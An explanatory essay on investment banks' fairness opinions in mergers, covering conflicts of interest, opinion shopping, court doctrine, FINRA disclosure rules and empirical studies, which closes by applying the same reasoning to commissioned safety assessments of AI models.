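Bankers who agree on every number can still disagree about what makes a price fair. Suppose Calder is worth $1.1 billion on its own, and a buyer could save $400 million by combining the two companies' depots. A price of $1.2 billion is fair if it only has to exceed Calder's value as an independent company. If a fair price is one that equals would reach through hard bargaining, the two sides might split the savings and settle on $1.3 billion. If it is the price an auction would bring, two bidders who could both make those savings might push each other close to $1.5 billion.

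Bebchuk and Kahan found that each of these definitions had respectable supporters, that courts had not chosen between them, and that banks generally did not disclose which one they had used. Davidoff attributes the nondisclosure to the banks' fear of lawsuits, since a definition would give plaintiffs one more thing to attack.

The test can also change with what managers want. In a friendly deal, banks ask whether a reasonable board could accept the price. When managers are fighting a hostile bid, banks ask whether the price is "adequate", meaning that the company couldn't get a better one. A bank could therefore truthfully tell Calder's board that $1.2 billion is fair from a buyer the managers like and inadequate from a buyer they dislike. Carney (1992), in *Fairness Opinions*, mentions a bank that valued a company at $45 a share when a hostile bidder appeared, and within a year called $38.50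 fair in a friendly sale. The change suited the managers, though the company may have become less valuable in the meantime.

### Fees and future clients

A bank with a contingent fee gets paid only, or mostly, if the deal closes. In the 1980s Morgan Stanley was to receive $3.794 million if the utilities Cleveland Electric and Toledo Edison merged and $350,000 if they did not, so about 91 percent of its fee depended on the merger. The practice was still common when Davidoff wrote. For example, the bank that advised Maytag expected about $17.4 million, roughly 90 percent of it contingent.

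A reasonable argument for such fees is that they encourage bankers to find buyers and finish the job, and that a fee set as a percentage of the price also rewards them for getting a higher one. Bebchuk and Kahan tested the second point with an example in which a bank earns 0.1 percent of the price, or $100,000 on a $100 million sale. If the bank insists on $110 million and succeeds, it earns $10,000 more, but if the buyer walks away, it loses the $100,000. Insisting is worthwhile for the bank only if the chance of losing the deal is below about one in eleven.

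The shareholders would usually want the bank to take a bigger risk. If their company is worth $70 million without a sale, they gain $30 million at the lower price and $40 million at the higher one, so they should want the bank to insist on the higher price unless the chance of losing the deal is above one in four. When that chance is between one in eleven and one in four, the bank does better by calling the lower price fair.

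Paying a flat fee for the opinion does not fully solve the problem, because the bank still loses the rest of its work on the deal if the deal fails. Bebchuk and Kahan think the hope of future clients could influence banks much more than the fee on any one deal, because managers pick banks and would soon hear about one that had wrecked a sale. Davidoff cites a 1996 Delaware case involving the Dairy Mart convenience stores, in which there was evidence that a bank had changed its opinion from negative to positive at management's request to secure future business.

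Managers can get the answer they want even from honest bankers, through opinion shopping. Suppose five banks would sincerely put the lowest fair price for Calder at $1.0, $1.1, $1.2, $1.3 and $1.4 billion. Managers who want to sell at $1.05 billion only need to know which bank tends to give low valuations, and hire it. That bank will call the price fair, and the board will never hear from the other four.

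Bebchuk and Kahan doubt that a bank that approves bad prices will lose its reputation and make its opinions worthless, because courts look at a bank's general standing and not at its record on fairness opinions. The bank Dillon Read, for example, told the directors of Stokely-Van Camp that $55 a share was fair in a management buyout, and Quaker Oats then bought the company for $77. In 1988, a federal appeals court still gave weight to a Dillon Read opinion in a different case. A bank risks little as long as it stays within the wide range of defensible prices.

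Critics cite the buyout of Metromedia, which owned television stations. *Fairness Opinions as Magic Pieces of Paper* (Oesterle, 1992) recounts how Metromedia's chief executive, John Kluge, and three other officers proposed in 1983 to buy the company for around $40 a share. A committee of directors hired two banks, and both endorsed a price only 69 cents a share higher. Within about two years, Metromedia had sold its assets for enough to have paid the old shareholders around $84 a share more than they received. In a later lawsuit, shareholders alleged that most of both banks' fees had depended on the buyout. New York's highest court dismissed the suit because an earlier settlement had released the banks, so nobody tested the valuations at trial.

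Oesterle also noticed that the banks' mistakes mostly favored the boards that had hired them. If valuation were merely difficult, banks would also sometimes set the value too high when managers were buying the company, or too low when managers were fighting off a bidder. He found few such cases. This suggests bias, but his examples come largely from lawsuits and news reports. Shareholders rarely sue over an error that helped them, so many of the opposite mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

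### The one-way gate

Oesterle mainly criticized the courts for creating what he called a "one-way gate". Judges treat a board's good-faith reliance on a fairness opinion as evidence of care. If the opinion turns out to be shoddy, the board loses that evidence but is no worse off than if it had never bought one.

A board in this position has little legal reason to pay for careful work. A better opinion would protect the directors no more than a poor one that looks respectable, and it might contain bad news. Saul Cohen, general counsel of the bank Drexel Burnham, told a panel that people should see a fairness opinion as little more than a "magic" piece of paper needed to close deals.

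Davidoff found much the same pattern fourteen years later. Delaware judges kept citing fairness opinions as strong evidence that a board had acted properly and as grounds for protection under section 141(e), but they seldom examined the valuations behind them. However, Oesterle lists three cases in which courts held an unexplained opinion against a board, and RBC's opinion did not protect Rural/Metro's directors.

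Oesterle wanted judges to treat a fairness opinion as evidence against the board if the board paid a contingent fee for it and then relied heavily on it to persuade shareholders or a court. He would not punish directors who chose a bank with no apparent conflict of interest, gave it enough time and questioned its work, even if the bank turned out to be incompetent.

This would give directors a reason to care about quality, but a judge who knows that a company later sold for three times the price may easily conclude that the opinion was contrived. Oesterle's test is safest where it depends on facts that existed at the time, such as how the board paid the bank and what questions it asked.

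### The case for leaving fairness opinions alone

Carney opened his article by listing more than a dozen dubious fairness opinions. He still thought lawmakers should do nothing, because he believed the critics had misunderstood what the opinions were for.

Carney believed the real mistake was *Van Gorkom*, which he nicknamed the "Investment Bankers' Civil Relief Act of 1985". He argued that how much information to gather before a decision is itself a business decision, which judges should have left to the board. Because they didn't, directors needed some way to satisfy them. Fairness opinions made deals more expensive, but they restored the protection of the business judgment rule and let boards keep taking risks. On this view, requiring more elaborate opinions would only add to the expense.

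Carney also argued that judges could not enforce a standard of quality, because a banker has to guess what unknown buyers might pay for reasons only they know, while an accountant checks records of past events. He recalled a sale in which the bankers told the board that the offer was too high for any chart they might prepare. Even on the most optimistic forecasts, the buyer would earn less than 2 percent a year, so it apparently knew something that the company did not. He thought a checklist for such work would create an "illusion of precision".

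Carney thought shareholders had other protection. They could write limits on buyouts into the company's charter, and they could turn to independent directors and to courts willing to set aside unfair deals. He also knew of no case in which shareholders had agreed to sell for less than the market price before the announcement.

Oesterle answered that judges cannot avoid evaluating fairness opinions, because they must do so whenever directors claim to have reasonably relied on one or a company sues its bank for bad work. He added that an offer above the market price proves little when managers are the buyers, because they may know about value that the market price doesn't reflect. The same managers can also block a charter amendment that would stop them.

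Carney's warning about lawsuits against banks is persuasive, since the Calder table shows how hard it would be for a court to tell a careless valuation from an unlucky one. But he also concedes much of what the critics say. He wrote that the letters provide more protection than information, and if so, a judge learns little about a board's care from the fact that it bought one. His argument is weaker against disclosure, since a bank can easily tell shareholders how it gets paid.

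### What banks must now disclose

American regulators chose disclosure. The rule that became FINRA Rule 5150 took effect in December 2007. Apart from contingent fees, FINRA requires a bank whose opinion will reach public shareholders to disclose:

- whether it has advised any party to the deal;
- any material paid relationship with a party during the past two years, or one that both sides expect in the future;
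- whether it verified the important information that the company supplied, and which parts;
- whether a fairness committee approved the opinion;
- whether the opinion covers what officers, directors and employees will receive compared with public shareholders.

Banks also need written procedures for approving opinions and for deciding whether the valuation methods are appropriate. A bank can choose when to use a fairness committee, but if it uses one, people from outside the deal team must review and approve the opinion. That is a real improvement over a committee of the bankers who expect to earn the fee.

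Rule 5150 requires a bank to disclose that its fee is contingent but not how large the fee is, according to the SEC's order in the Federal Register. One commenter had asked the SEC to require the amount, but the SEC thought it was enough to alert shareholders that the bank stood to gain. Davidoff had already objected to leaving out the amount in a 2006 draft, because a larger fee is more likely to bias the bank. A bank can use the same sentence whether it has $50,000 or $15 million at stake. Other federal rules also call for disclosure of banks' pay, but Davidoff found that SEC staff often let companies describe a fee merely as "customary".

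The bank does not have to verify anything either. If it checked none of the company's figures, it only has to say so in one general statement, and banks were already including such statements in their letters. The rule on relationships covers only future work that both sides expect, so it probably doesn't cover work a bank privately hopes to get, such as the work RBC hoped for when it ran the sale of Rural/Metro.

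Rule 5150 does not ban contingent fees or stop managers from choosing the bank. It also does not define a fair price or require the bank to state its valuation range. Calder's shareholders would learn that their bank gets paid if the deal closes, but the bank could omit from its letter that $1.2 billion was near the bottom of what it thought the company was worth.

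## What do studies show about the information in fairness opinions?

The valuations behind fairness opinions contain some information about what companies are worth, but banks also adjust them toward the negotiated price. Banks' valuations of Delaware companies fell when their shareholders became more likely to sue over low prices.

The effect of a fairness opinion on a target (the company being bought) is hard to measure because almost every target has one, which leaves few targets without one for comparison. *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* (Liu, 2015) reports that 98.5 percent of targets had an opinion in a hand-collected sample of 2,768 American takeovers from 1996 to 2011. Only about a third of acquirers bought one, so researchers have mostly compared acquirers that bought an opinion with those that didn't.

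### Deals with and without an opinion

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied deals from 1994 to 2003, in which 80 percent of targets and 37 percent of acquirers had an opinion. The targets' opinions did not affect how deals turned out. This is consistent with the complaint that opinions are rubber stamps, but it is weak evidence because the data can miss cases where a bank privately refused to call a price fair. If the board then walks away, there may be no deal for researchers to count. If the buyer raises its offer instead, they see an ordinary deal with an ordinary opinion. Liu's thesis documents an example of a raised offer, reproducing an opinion that the initial offer was unfair and another that the revised offer was fair.

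The results for acquirers look contradictory. Acquirers with a fairness opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and an even lower one if several advisers gave opinions. Yet their shares did 2.3 percent worse than other acquirers' shares when they announced the deal, especially if the premium was high.

An acquirer can pay a lower premium and still do worse if the target is worth less to it. Suppose an acquirer worth $10 billion pays $2.8 billion, a 40 percent premium, for a company that trades at $2 billion. If the company is worth $2.9 billion to the acquirer, the acquirer gains $100 million, or 1 percent of its own value. A similar acquirer buys an opinion, bargains harder and pays $2.7 billion, a 35 percent premium, for a company that also trades at $2 billion but is worth $2.57 billion to it. It loses $130 million, or 1.3 percent of its own value. The acquirer with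 the opinion paid less but did 2.3 percentage points worse. Kisgen and colleagues concluded that investors were skeptical of deals in which the acquirer had an opinion.

Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that shareholders of both acquirers and targets marked down deals with fairness opinions, though less so if the bank had a good reputation. Boards seemed to want the opinions for legal protection. The study relied on a commercial database, and when Liu checked that database against company filings, it was missing about a third of acquirers' opinions. Kisgen and colleagues had warned that its records were incomplete, especially for targets. Nearly all targets have an opinion, so many of those recorded without one probably had one, which makes the result for targets doubtful.

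### The selection problem

Boards are more likely to buy opinions for some deals than for others. In Liu's sample, deals in which the acquirer had an opinion averaged $4.11 billion, and the others averaged $1.59 billion. A board might also buy an opinion because it has doubts about the deal or expects shareholders to be angry. Such a deal would probably disappoint investors even without the opinion, but in a simple comparison the opinion would appear to be the cause. Researchers can adjust for a deal's size and industry, but not for doubts that the directors never wrote down.

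After making the usual adjustments, Liu found that acquirers with opinions had returns 2.1 to 2.3 percent lower, almost exactly the earlier result. Liu then identified a reason to buy an opinion that was unrelated to the deal's quality. The main American stock exchanges require an acquirer that pays with new shares to hold a shareholder vote if those shares amount to at least 20 percent of its existing shares. Managers who need votes want an opinion to show shareholders, and the chance of an opinion jumps by about 48 percentage points at the threshold.

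An acquirer issuing 21 percent should otherwise be much like one issuing 19 percent. If returns also jump at 20 percent, the opinions might be responsible. Only some acquirers buy an opinion because of the threshold, so the estimated effect of an opinion is the jump in returns divided by the jump in the chance of having one. For example, a jump of 2.75 points in average returns, divided by 0.48, implies that an opinion adds about 5.7 points, roughly what Liu estimated.

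So an opinion appears to cost an acquirer 2.2 percent or earn it 5.7 percent, depending on the method used to analyze the same deals. Liu convincingly explains the negative figure. Investors tend to mark down acquirers that issue a lot of shares, perhaps because managers prefer to pay with shares when they are overpriced. Those acquirers also have to hold a shareholder vote, so they buy opinions, and the simpler method doesn't separate the effect of issuing shares from the effect of the opinion.

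The positive figure is much less certain. When Liu compared only deals with share issues between 10 and 30 percent, the gain was no longer statistically significant, although Liu still found one using a different statistical method. The result does have some other support, since Liu found no similar jump at 15 or 25 percent and no sign of companies clustering just below 20 percent.

A bigger problem is that the vote requirement also begins at 20 percent. Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, used the same threshold and attributed the higher returns to the vote. Among deals paid for entirely in shares, acquirers that had to hold a vote had returns 4.3 percent higher. The gain was concentrated among acquirers with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, which have the staff to study a deal. Liu co-wrote both works, but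 the vote and the opinion cannot each explain the whole increase. The vote is the more likely cause, because managers who know that shareholders can reject a deal have a reason to find a better one. Li and colleagues also found that some managers paid partly in cash to stay below 20 percent, and that acquirers avoiding a vote had returns 3 percent lower. This weakens the assumption that companies on either side of the threshold are alike.

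Liu reached a more modest conclusion in a later article, *The Wealth Effects of Fairness Opinions in Takeovers* (2018). Liu found that fairness opinions did not hurt the shareholders of acquirers that had filed proxy statements. The opinions seemed to help those shareholders only after the disclosure rule that became FINRA Rule 5150 took effect. This line of research can probably support no stronger claim than that fairness opinions do not harm acquirers.

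### Are the valuations accurate?

Nearly every fairness opinion reaches the same conclusion, so researchers can learn more from the valuations behind the opinions, which differ. Cain's dissertation at Purdue University, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, examined mergers from 1998 to 2005. The research grew into a paper with David Denis. The sample had more than 500 valuations, according to a 2012 press article about the research, *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As*.

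Cain found that acquirers' banks valued targets well above the offer price, while targets' banks were right on average. High valuations help acquirers' banks, which have to show that their clients are not overpaying. But even honest banks would tend to value targets above the price, because companies mostly bid for targets they think are worth more than the price.

The finding that targets' banks were right on average also proves less than it seems to. If valuations are judged against the offer price, a bank that copied that price into its valuation would appear perfectly accurate.

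Cain's evidence from the stock market is more persuasive. Shareholders see the valuations in the proxy statement, which the company files after the deal is public. When the target's bank had valued the target above the offer price, the acquirer's shares tended to rise around the filing date, apparently because investors learned that the acquirer was getting a bargain. They could not have learned this if the bank had just copied the offer price. But they may have been reacting to the managers' forecasts behind the valuation rather than to the bank's own judgment.

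Cain and Denis (2010), in *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, also found that top-tier banks were more accurate than others, and that accuracy was unrelated to whether the bank's fee was contingent. Makhija and Narayanan found no effect of contingent fees either. Calomiris and his co-author studied cash tender offers and found no sign that an acquirer's past business with a bank had corrupted the bank's advice to the target. These results count against the idea that the fee on a single deal determines the bank's opinion. They provide little evidence about whether the hope of winning future clients influences it, because researchers cannot look up what a bank hopes for.

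Shaffer (2019), in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, used later share prices as a better measure of a target's value than the deal price. He took discounted cash flow valuations of listed targets from 2006 to 2016 and looked for deals that collapsed unexpectedly after shareholders had received the valuation, usually because regulators objected. Because these targets stayed independent, their later share prices gave some indication of what they had been worth. Targets with higher valuations did better over the following months and years, even when compared with targets that had lost equally generous offers.

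This finding is the best evidence that bankers know something the market does not. Shaffer suggests that they see private information, or that careful valuation works when shares are mispriced. However, the sample of failed deals is small, and mergers that regulators oppose are not typical.

For completed deals, Shaffer inferred the target's value from the acquirer's later performance. The banks' valuations again improved on the target's pre-deal share price as an estimate of that value, probably because they sometimes included the savings from combining the two companies. His later article, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?*, also found that the valuations contain information that the share price does not. Both results are evidence against some critics' view that the premium over the market price gives directors of a listed company all the information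 they need.

### How far banks adjust their numbers

Shaffer also tested whether banks worked backwards from the price. Finance theory and industry custom indicate fairly clearly what discount rate a bank should use, so he estimated that rate and measured how far each bank departed from it. When the negotiated premium was five percentage points lower, banks raised the discount rate by 0.1 percentage points on average.

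That was enough to lower a typical valuation by about 1.5 points of premium. Shares of Calder, the trucking company, trade at a total of $950 million, so if the buyer cuts its offer by five points of premium, the price falls by $47.5 million. A bank that behaved like those in the study would cut its valuation by about $14 million. A bank that merely rubber-stamped the deal would cut it by the full $47.5 million, so on this measure the banks in the study made about 30 percent of the adjustment that a rubber-stamping bank would make.

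The true figure could be higher, because a bank can also adjust its growth rate, its forecasts or its choice of similar companies. It could also be lower, because if Shaffer's estimate left out some of a company's risks, those risks would justify both a lower price and a higher discount rate.

Banks have similar freedom when they pick the companies to compare with the target. Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions* that banks mainly chose companies with similar products, as a careful analyst would. But the banks also favored large, fast-growing companies with high market values relative to their earnings or sales. These choices were associated with higher premiums, as one would expect if targets' banks were using them to bargain for a higher price.

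The lists of comparable companies can also help predict takeovers. *Neglected Peers in Merger Valuations* (Guo, Liu and Tu, 2023) reports that companies a bank named as comparable were more than twice as likely to become takeover targets as similar companies that no bank had named. Investors mostly overlooked this when the lists came out. A fairness opinion may therefore contain a good deal of information about an industry without showing the board whether the price of its own deal is right.

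### What happens when lawsuits become more likely

Claudia Imperatore, Gabriel Pundrich, Rodrigo Verdi and Benjamin Yost ran the most direct test so far of the claim that fairness opinions are legal cover. If banks write valuations partly to protect their clients in court, the valuations should change when the risk of a lawsuit changes. Yost (2024) summarizes the results in *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*.

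The test depends on a right called appraisal, which lets shareholders refuse a merger price and ask a judge to value their shares. In May 2007 a Delaware court made appraisal claims less risky for investors, and in August the state amended its law so that investors would earn interest while they waited. Investors then used appraisal far more often, and by 2013–2015 nearly one in three Delaware targets faced a claim. Other merger lawsuits had become more common too. The researchers compared Delaware targets with targets incorporated elsewhere, before and after 2007.

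Making it easier for shareholders to sue does not lower a company's value, so it should not have changed an honest valuation. But a low valuation makes a given price look generous, which helps defend the price if someone later complains that it was too low.

The researchers considered every group of comparison companies that the bank could have picked from each target's broad industry. They ranked these groups by typical valuation and recorded where the bank's actual choice stood. After 2007, the rank for Delaware targets fell by 16.2 percent of the average, relative to other targets. If the average choice had stood at the 50th percentile, for example, it would have dropped to about the 42nd. Discounted cash flow valuations fell by 5.2 percent relative to the deal price. If a bank would once have valued a company at its deal price of $1.2 billion, its valuation would have fallen by about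 $62 million.

The valuations rose back to roughly their pre-2008 level after Delaware court rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 sharply reduced merger lawsuits. That recovery is hard to explain by the financial crisis, which began soon after the earlier legal changes and might have hurt Delaware companies more than others.

The effect was stronger in deals where shareholders had reason to distrust their managers and so most needed an honest valuation, such as management buyouts and deals that the chief executive helped negotiate without an independent committee.

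The low valuations also seem to have held down appraisal claims. Claims rose by 11.4 percent among Delaware targets whose banks had picked highly valued comparison companies, and by 7 percent among those whose banks had picked lower-valued ones. Premiums rose for the first group and fell slightly for the second, so the protection against claims may have meant a lower price for shareholders. The evidence on premiums is weaker, because a struggling company would legitimately be compared with lower-valued companies and would also attract a lower premium.

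The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Summary of “The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations”* (Imperatore and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the study, which used 663 valuations and reported a 32.8 percent fall in the value of the chosen companies, twice the later figure. That version found the bias only in large deals, and the bias was greater when the target's chief executive was going to work for the merged company and owned few shares in the target.

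Eaton and colleagues found that banks chose comparison companies with high valuations. This is compatible with the finding above, because a bank can favor such companies in general but do so somewhat less when its client fears a lawsuit.

Older evidence on legal cover is harder to interpret. Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, found that acquirers' use of opinions changed significantly after *Van Gorkom*, even for companies outside Delaware. But comparing the years before and after the 1985 ruling cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the takeover market. The size of the two companies and the volatility of their shares also influenced acquirers' decisions, which fits the idea that boards wanted information too.

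In Delaware, the threat of lawsuits seems to have made banks' valuations less honest, probably because the shareholders who might sue would read them.

### A sudden demand for letters

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell company that raises cash from the public, usually at $10 a share, then merges with a private business to take it onto the stock market. Before the merger, public shareholders can ask for their $10 back. For them, a merger is fair only if a share in the combined company will be worth at least $10.

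Tuch (2023), in *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform*, reviewed all 387 SPAC mergers completed between January 2019 and January 2023. In March 2022 the SEC proposed requiring SPACs to disclose whether they considered a merger fair to public shareholders. The share of deals with a fairness opinion was about 13 percent among those announced before the proposal and 61 percent among those announced after it, although only 18 of the later deals had closed by the end of the study. All 59 opinions in the sample called the deal fair.

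Most of the opinions, forty-five, addressed fairness to the SPAC itself, and only six explicitly addressed fairness to its public shareholders. A deal can be fair to the SPAC but unfair to those shareholders because the SPAC's founders get shares very cheaply. Suppose a SPAC raises $100 million by selling 10 million shares, and its founders get another 2.5 million for almost nothing. It then buys a business worth $400 million with 40 million new shares, valued at $10 each. On paper, the SPAC has paid exactly what the business is worth. But the combined company has $500 million of value and 52.5 million shares, so each share is worth about $9.52. Public shareholders would have done better to redeem their shares for $10 each.

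Tuch found that only one of the opinions claiming to address public shareholders included analysis to support the claim. The median disclosed fee was $450,000. Small firms wrote almost all of the opinions, even though large banks such as Goldman Sachs often worked on the same deals in other roles.

Tuch was consulting on related lawsuits at the time, and SPACs are an unusual part of the market, but anyone can check most of these criticisms by reading the letters. When regulators created a sudden demand for proof of fairness, boards easily bought letters, but these rarely contained the analysis shareholders needed.

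### When a paid opinion informs

A paid opinion is most useful to people who can see the bank's numbers and compare them with something the bank did not choose. Investors in Cain's study learned from the gap between the valuation and the offer. Shaffer could detect bias because convention limits the discount rates a bank can reasonably use. Readers learn far less from the word "fair", since almost every opinion that reaches the public contains it.

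Criticism of the numbers may also improve them. Shaffer found that banks had adjusted their discount rates less in recent years, and thinks this is probably because a Delaware judgment, *In re Southern Peru*, criticized Goldman Sachs for valuations that justified a price after the fact.

Directors can also learn from comparing different banks' valuations. *How Investment Banks' Disagreement over Valuation Contributes to the Winner's Curse* reports that when banks disagree about a target's value, acquirers are more prone to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder wins by overestimating that value. A board with only one valuation cannot see this disagreement. Liu (2020), in *The Information Provision in the Corporate Acquisition Process*, found that targets were more likely to get a second opinion when managers or banks had conflicts of interest, such as when the bank handling the sale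 also offered to lend to the buyer.

Liu reports that second opinions also benefit shareholders, but the estimate in the earlier thesis is hard to believe. It implies that a second opinion raised the return on the target's shares by 31 percent over about two months. Something else about those deals probably explains much of that increase.

The usefulness of a bank's analysis also depends on when directors receive it. When the oil services company Baker Hughes bought a competitor, BJ Services, in 2009, its bank presented a preliminary analysis in July and gave its fairness opinion on August 30, the day before the companies announced the merger. The directors could still have used the bank's figures in July to bargain or walk away, but by August 30 they had a price, and the bank could do little in its letter except approve it.

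## When is a favorable opinion evidence of safety, or of care?

A favorable opinion can be evidence that the thing examined is acceptable, for example that a price is fair or a model is safe enough to release. It can also be evidence that the people who commissioned it were careful. Customers and bystanders mainly need to know whether the model is safe enough, while a judge in a negligence case has to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

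Safety and care can each exist without the other. Halden, the imaginary AI developer, might hire an excellent assessor, show it everything, and still release a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. A careless rival might buy a worthless letter about a model that happens to be harmless. Trans Union's directors lost because of how they made their decision, not because of the price.

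### How much a clean report should reassure a customer

Suppose one in ten models like Halden's is unacceptable, and an assessor clears 98 percent of the acceptable ones. The value of a clean report then depends on what share of the unacceptable models the assessor clears.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unacceptable, and a lenient assessor and a strict one each clear 882 of the 900 acceptable models. The lenient assessor also clears 90 of the unacceptable models, so about 9.3 percent of the 972 models it clears are unacceptable. A customer who already thought there was a 10 percent chance of a bad model learns almost nothing from that clearance. The strict assessor clears only 20 of the unacceptable models, so about 2.2 percent of the 902 models it clears are unacceptable.

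The likelihood ratio expresses this difference as one number:

Likelihood ratio = (chance of a clean report if the model is acceptable) / (chance of a clean report if it is unacceptable)

The ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, for the lenient assessor and 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, for the strict one. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of an acceptable model, a clean report raises them to 9.8 to 1 when it comes from the lenient assessor and to about 44 to 1 when it comes from the strict one.

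These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to observe. The lenient assessor could truthfully advertise that 91 percent of the models it cleared turned out fine, but an assessor that approved every model without examining it would score 90 percent. A better check would be to plant flaws in models and count how many each assessor misses.

An unfavorable report from the lenient assessor is much more informative than a favorable one. The assessor objects to 10 of the 100 unacceptable models and 18 of the 900 acceptable ones, so an objection raises the chance that a model is unacceptable from 10 percent to about 36 percent. A bank's refusal to give a fairness opinion is probably also more informative than a favorable opinion, but shareholders almost never see a refusal.

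### Shopping for a clean report

Now suppose Halden hires three strict assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favorable report. If the model is unacceptable, all three catch the problem 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The other 49 percent of the time, at least one clears the model and Halden can publish a favorable report. An acceptable model almost always gets at least one favorable report. A customer who reads the published report should therefore put the chance that the model is unacceptable at about 5 percent, more than twice as high as if Halden had hired one assessor.

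| Strict assessors hired | Chance that at least one clears an unacceptable model | Chance that the model is unacceptable, given one published clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 49% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.0% |

When a developer can choose among ten assessors, a clean report from a strict assessor is hardly better evidence of safety than one from a lenient assessor, even though all ten did honest work. If customers learned that two assessors had rejected the model before the third cleared it, they should put the chance that the model is bad at about 97 percent.

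*Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach 2014) analyzes the same problem in lawsuits. Its example is a soil test that misses real contamination 25 percent of the time. A polluter who pays for three tests has a 58 percent chance of at least one false all-clear, and a 94 percent chance with ten. When enough money is at stake, each side in the model keeps hiring experts until one gives a favorable opinion, and the court learns nothing from the experts.

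Judge Richard Posner had proposed that lawyers name every expert they approached before choosing a witness. Gelbach thought this would discourage shopping for experts but not end it, because conflicting results don't necessarily cancel out, and a party may gain by adding a good result to a bad one. For example, if one strict assessor rejects Halden's model, the chance that it is bad rises from 10 percent to about 82 percent. If a second strict assessor clears it, the chance falls only to about 48 percent, but Halden is still better off than with the rejection alone.

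The table probably overstates the damage for AI, because assessors who use similar methods will tend to miss the same flaws. If all strict assessors made identical mistakes, hiring more of them would not help Halden, or an honest company that wanted a second opinion. Skreta and Veldkamp modeled this in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* for credit ratings, which sellers of bonds and similar assets buy to reassure investors. In their model, sellers of simple assets gain little by shopping because rating agencies agree about those assets. When assets are complex, agencies disagree, and the ratings that sellers publish are too high on average even though each agency is unbiased. More competition between agencies makes this worse. Frontier models are complex and methods for testing them are new, so assessors may well disagree often enough to make shopping worthwhile.

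Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, found that shopping for ratings works even when investors are fully rational and raters always truthful, if investors can't see which agencies the seller has contacted. Investors allow for the bias on average, but they can't tell which sellers are hiding a bad rating, so some bad projects get funded. If investors can see every contact, they assume the worst about any rating the seller withholds, so sellers publish everything and the bias disappears. This is a strong argument for making AI developers list every assessor they have engaged.

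A list would not reveal that a developer had chosen a lenient assessor from the start, as managers can do with banks. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* cites a 2007 report that Moody's share of the market for rating commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 percent after it raised its standards. AI developers have even more control over the choice, because they decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

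A company can also shop for a favorable opinion by submitting many models to one assessor. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom worked for Meta's competitor Cohere, also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is within the leaderboard's margin of error, so a company with enough tries can pass rivals by luck alone.

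### Quiet withdrawals and narrow questions

Suppose 500 of 1,000 developers each hire one strict assessor and the other 500 hire nobody. The assessors clear 451 models and object to 49, of which 40 are unacceptable. If those 49 developers can end the assessment without telling anyone, customers see 549 developers with no report, and about 16 percent of their models are unacceptable. If the developers had to disclose that they ended it after a bad result, customers would know that the chance of an unacceptable model was 82 percent for those 49 and 10 percent for the 500 that hired nobody.

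The published clean reports keep their value as long as the 49 developers do not go on to hire other assessors, which would be shopping for a favorable opinion.

Suspicion of hidden tests can also hurt honest companies. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an expert who publicly commits to one test and may then privately run more, publishing only the results that help. Suppose that after Halden's public test, customers think there is a 50% chance that its model is acceptable. They also think there is a 50% chance that Halden ran a second, conclusive test, which it would publish only if the result was good. When no second result appears, they should lower their estimate that the model is acceptable from 50% to about 33%, even if Halden never ran the second test.

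Dai and colleagues found that the problem goes away if the audience knows the maximum number of extra tests the expert could run, because the expert can then publish that many results and prove that nothing is missing. An AI developer can run tests on its own computers almost without limit, so it can't easily prove that it has published all its internal results. It could prove this for outside assessments, which need its permission.

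A legal duty to publish may not be enough. Dai and colleagues mention that only about 41 percent of the 4,209 drug trials that were required to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year deadline.

Narrow questions can similarly weaken a clean report as evidence, even if no one hides a result. Suppose half of unacceptable models are too helpful to hackers and the other half are dangerous in some other way. Halden asks a strict assessor only about hacking. The assessor still clears 20 percent of the models with the hacking problem, but it also clears 98 percent of those with a different problem because it isn't looking for one. Overall, it clears 59 percent of unacceptable models. Even if every sentence in the report is true, the chance that a cleared model is unacceptable rises from 2.2 percent to 6.3 percent.

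A company that designs the test can do this deliberately. Suppose customers will buy a model if they think the chance that it is unacceptable is at most 5 percent. The test that is commercially best for Halden clears every acceptable model and 47 percent of the unacceptable ones, so a model with a clean report has just under a 5 percent chance of being unacceptable. Customers can know exactly how the test works and still be right to buy, by their own standard. But Halden has no commercial reason to pay for a test that would catch more of the unacceptable models.

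### When commissioning an opinion is a sign of care

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside checks on the leading AI companies, argues that a credible audit makes parts of reasonable care "demonstrable ex ante", meaning before any harm occurs. Businesses that adopt AI could document that they had followed recognized assessment practices, so they would be less exposed to a court's hindsight. This is a claim about care, so a court should assess it with a separate likelihood ratio, which is how much more often careful companies commission assessments than careless ones do.

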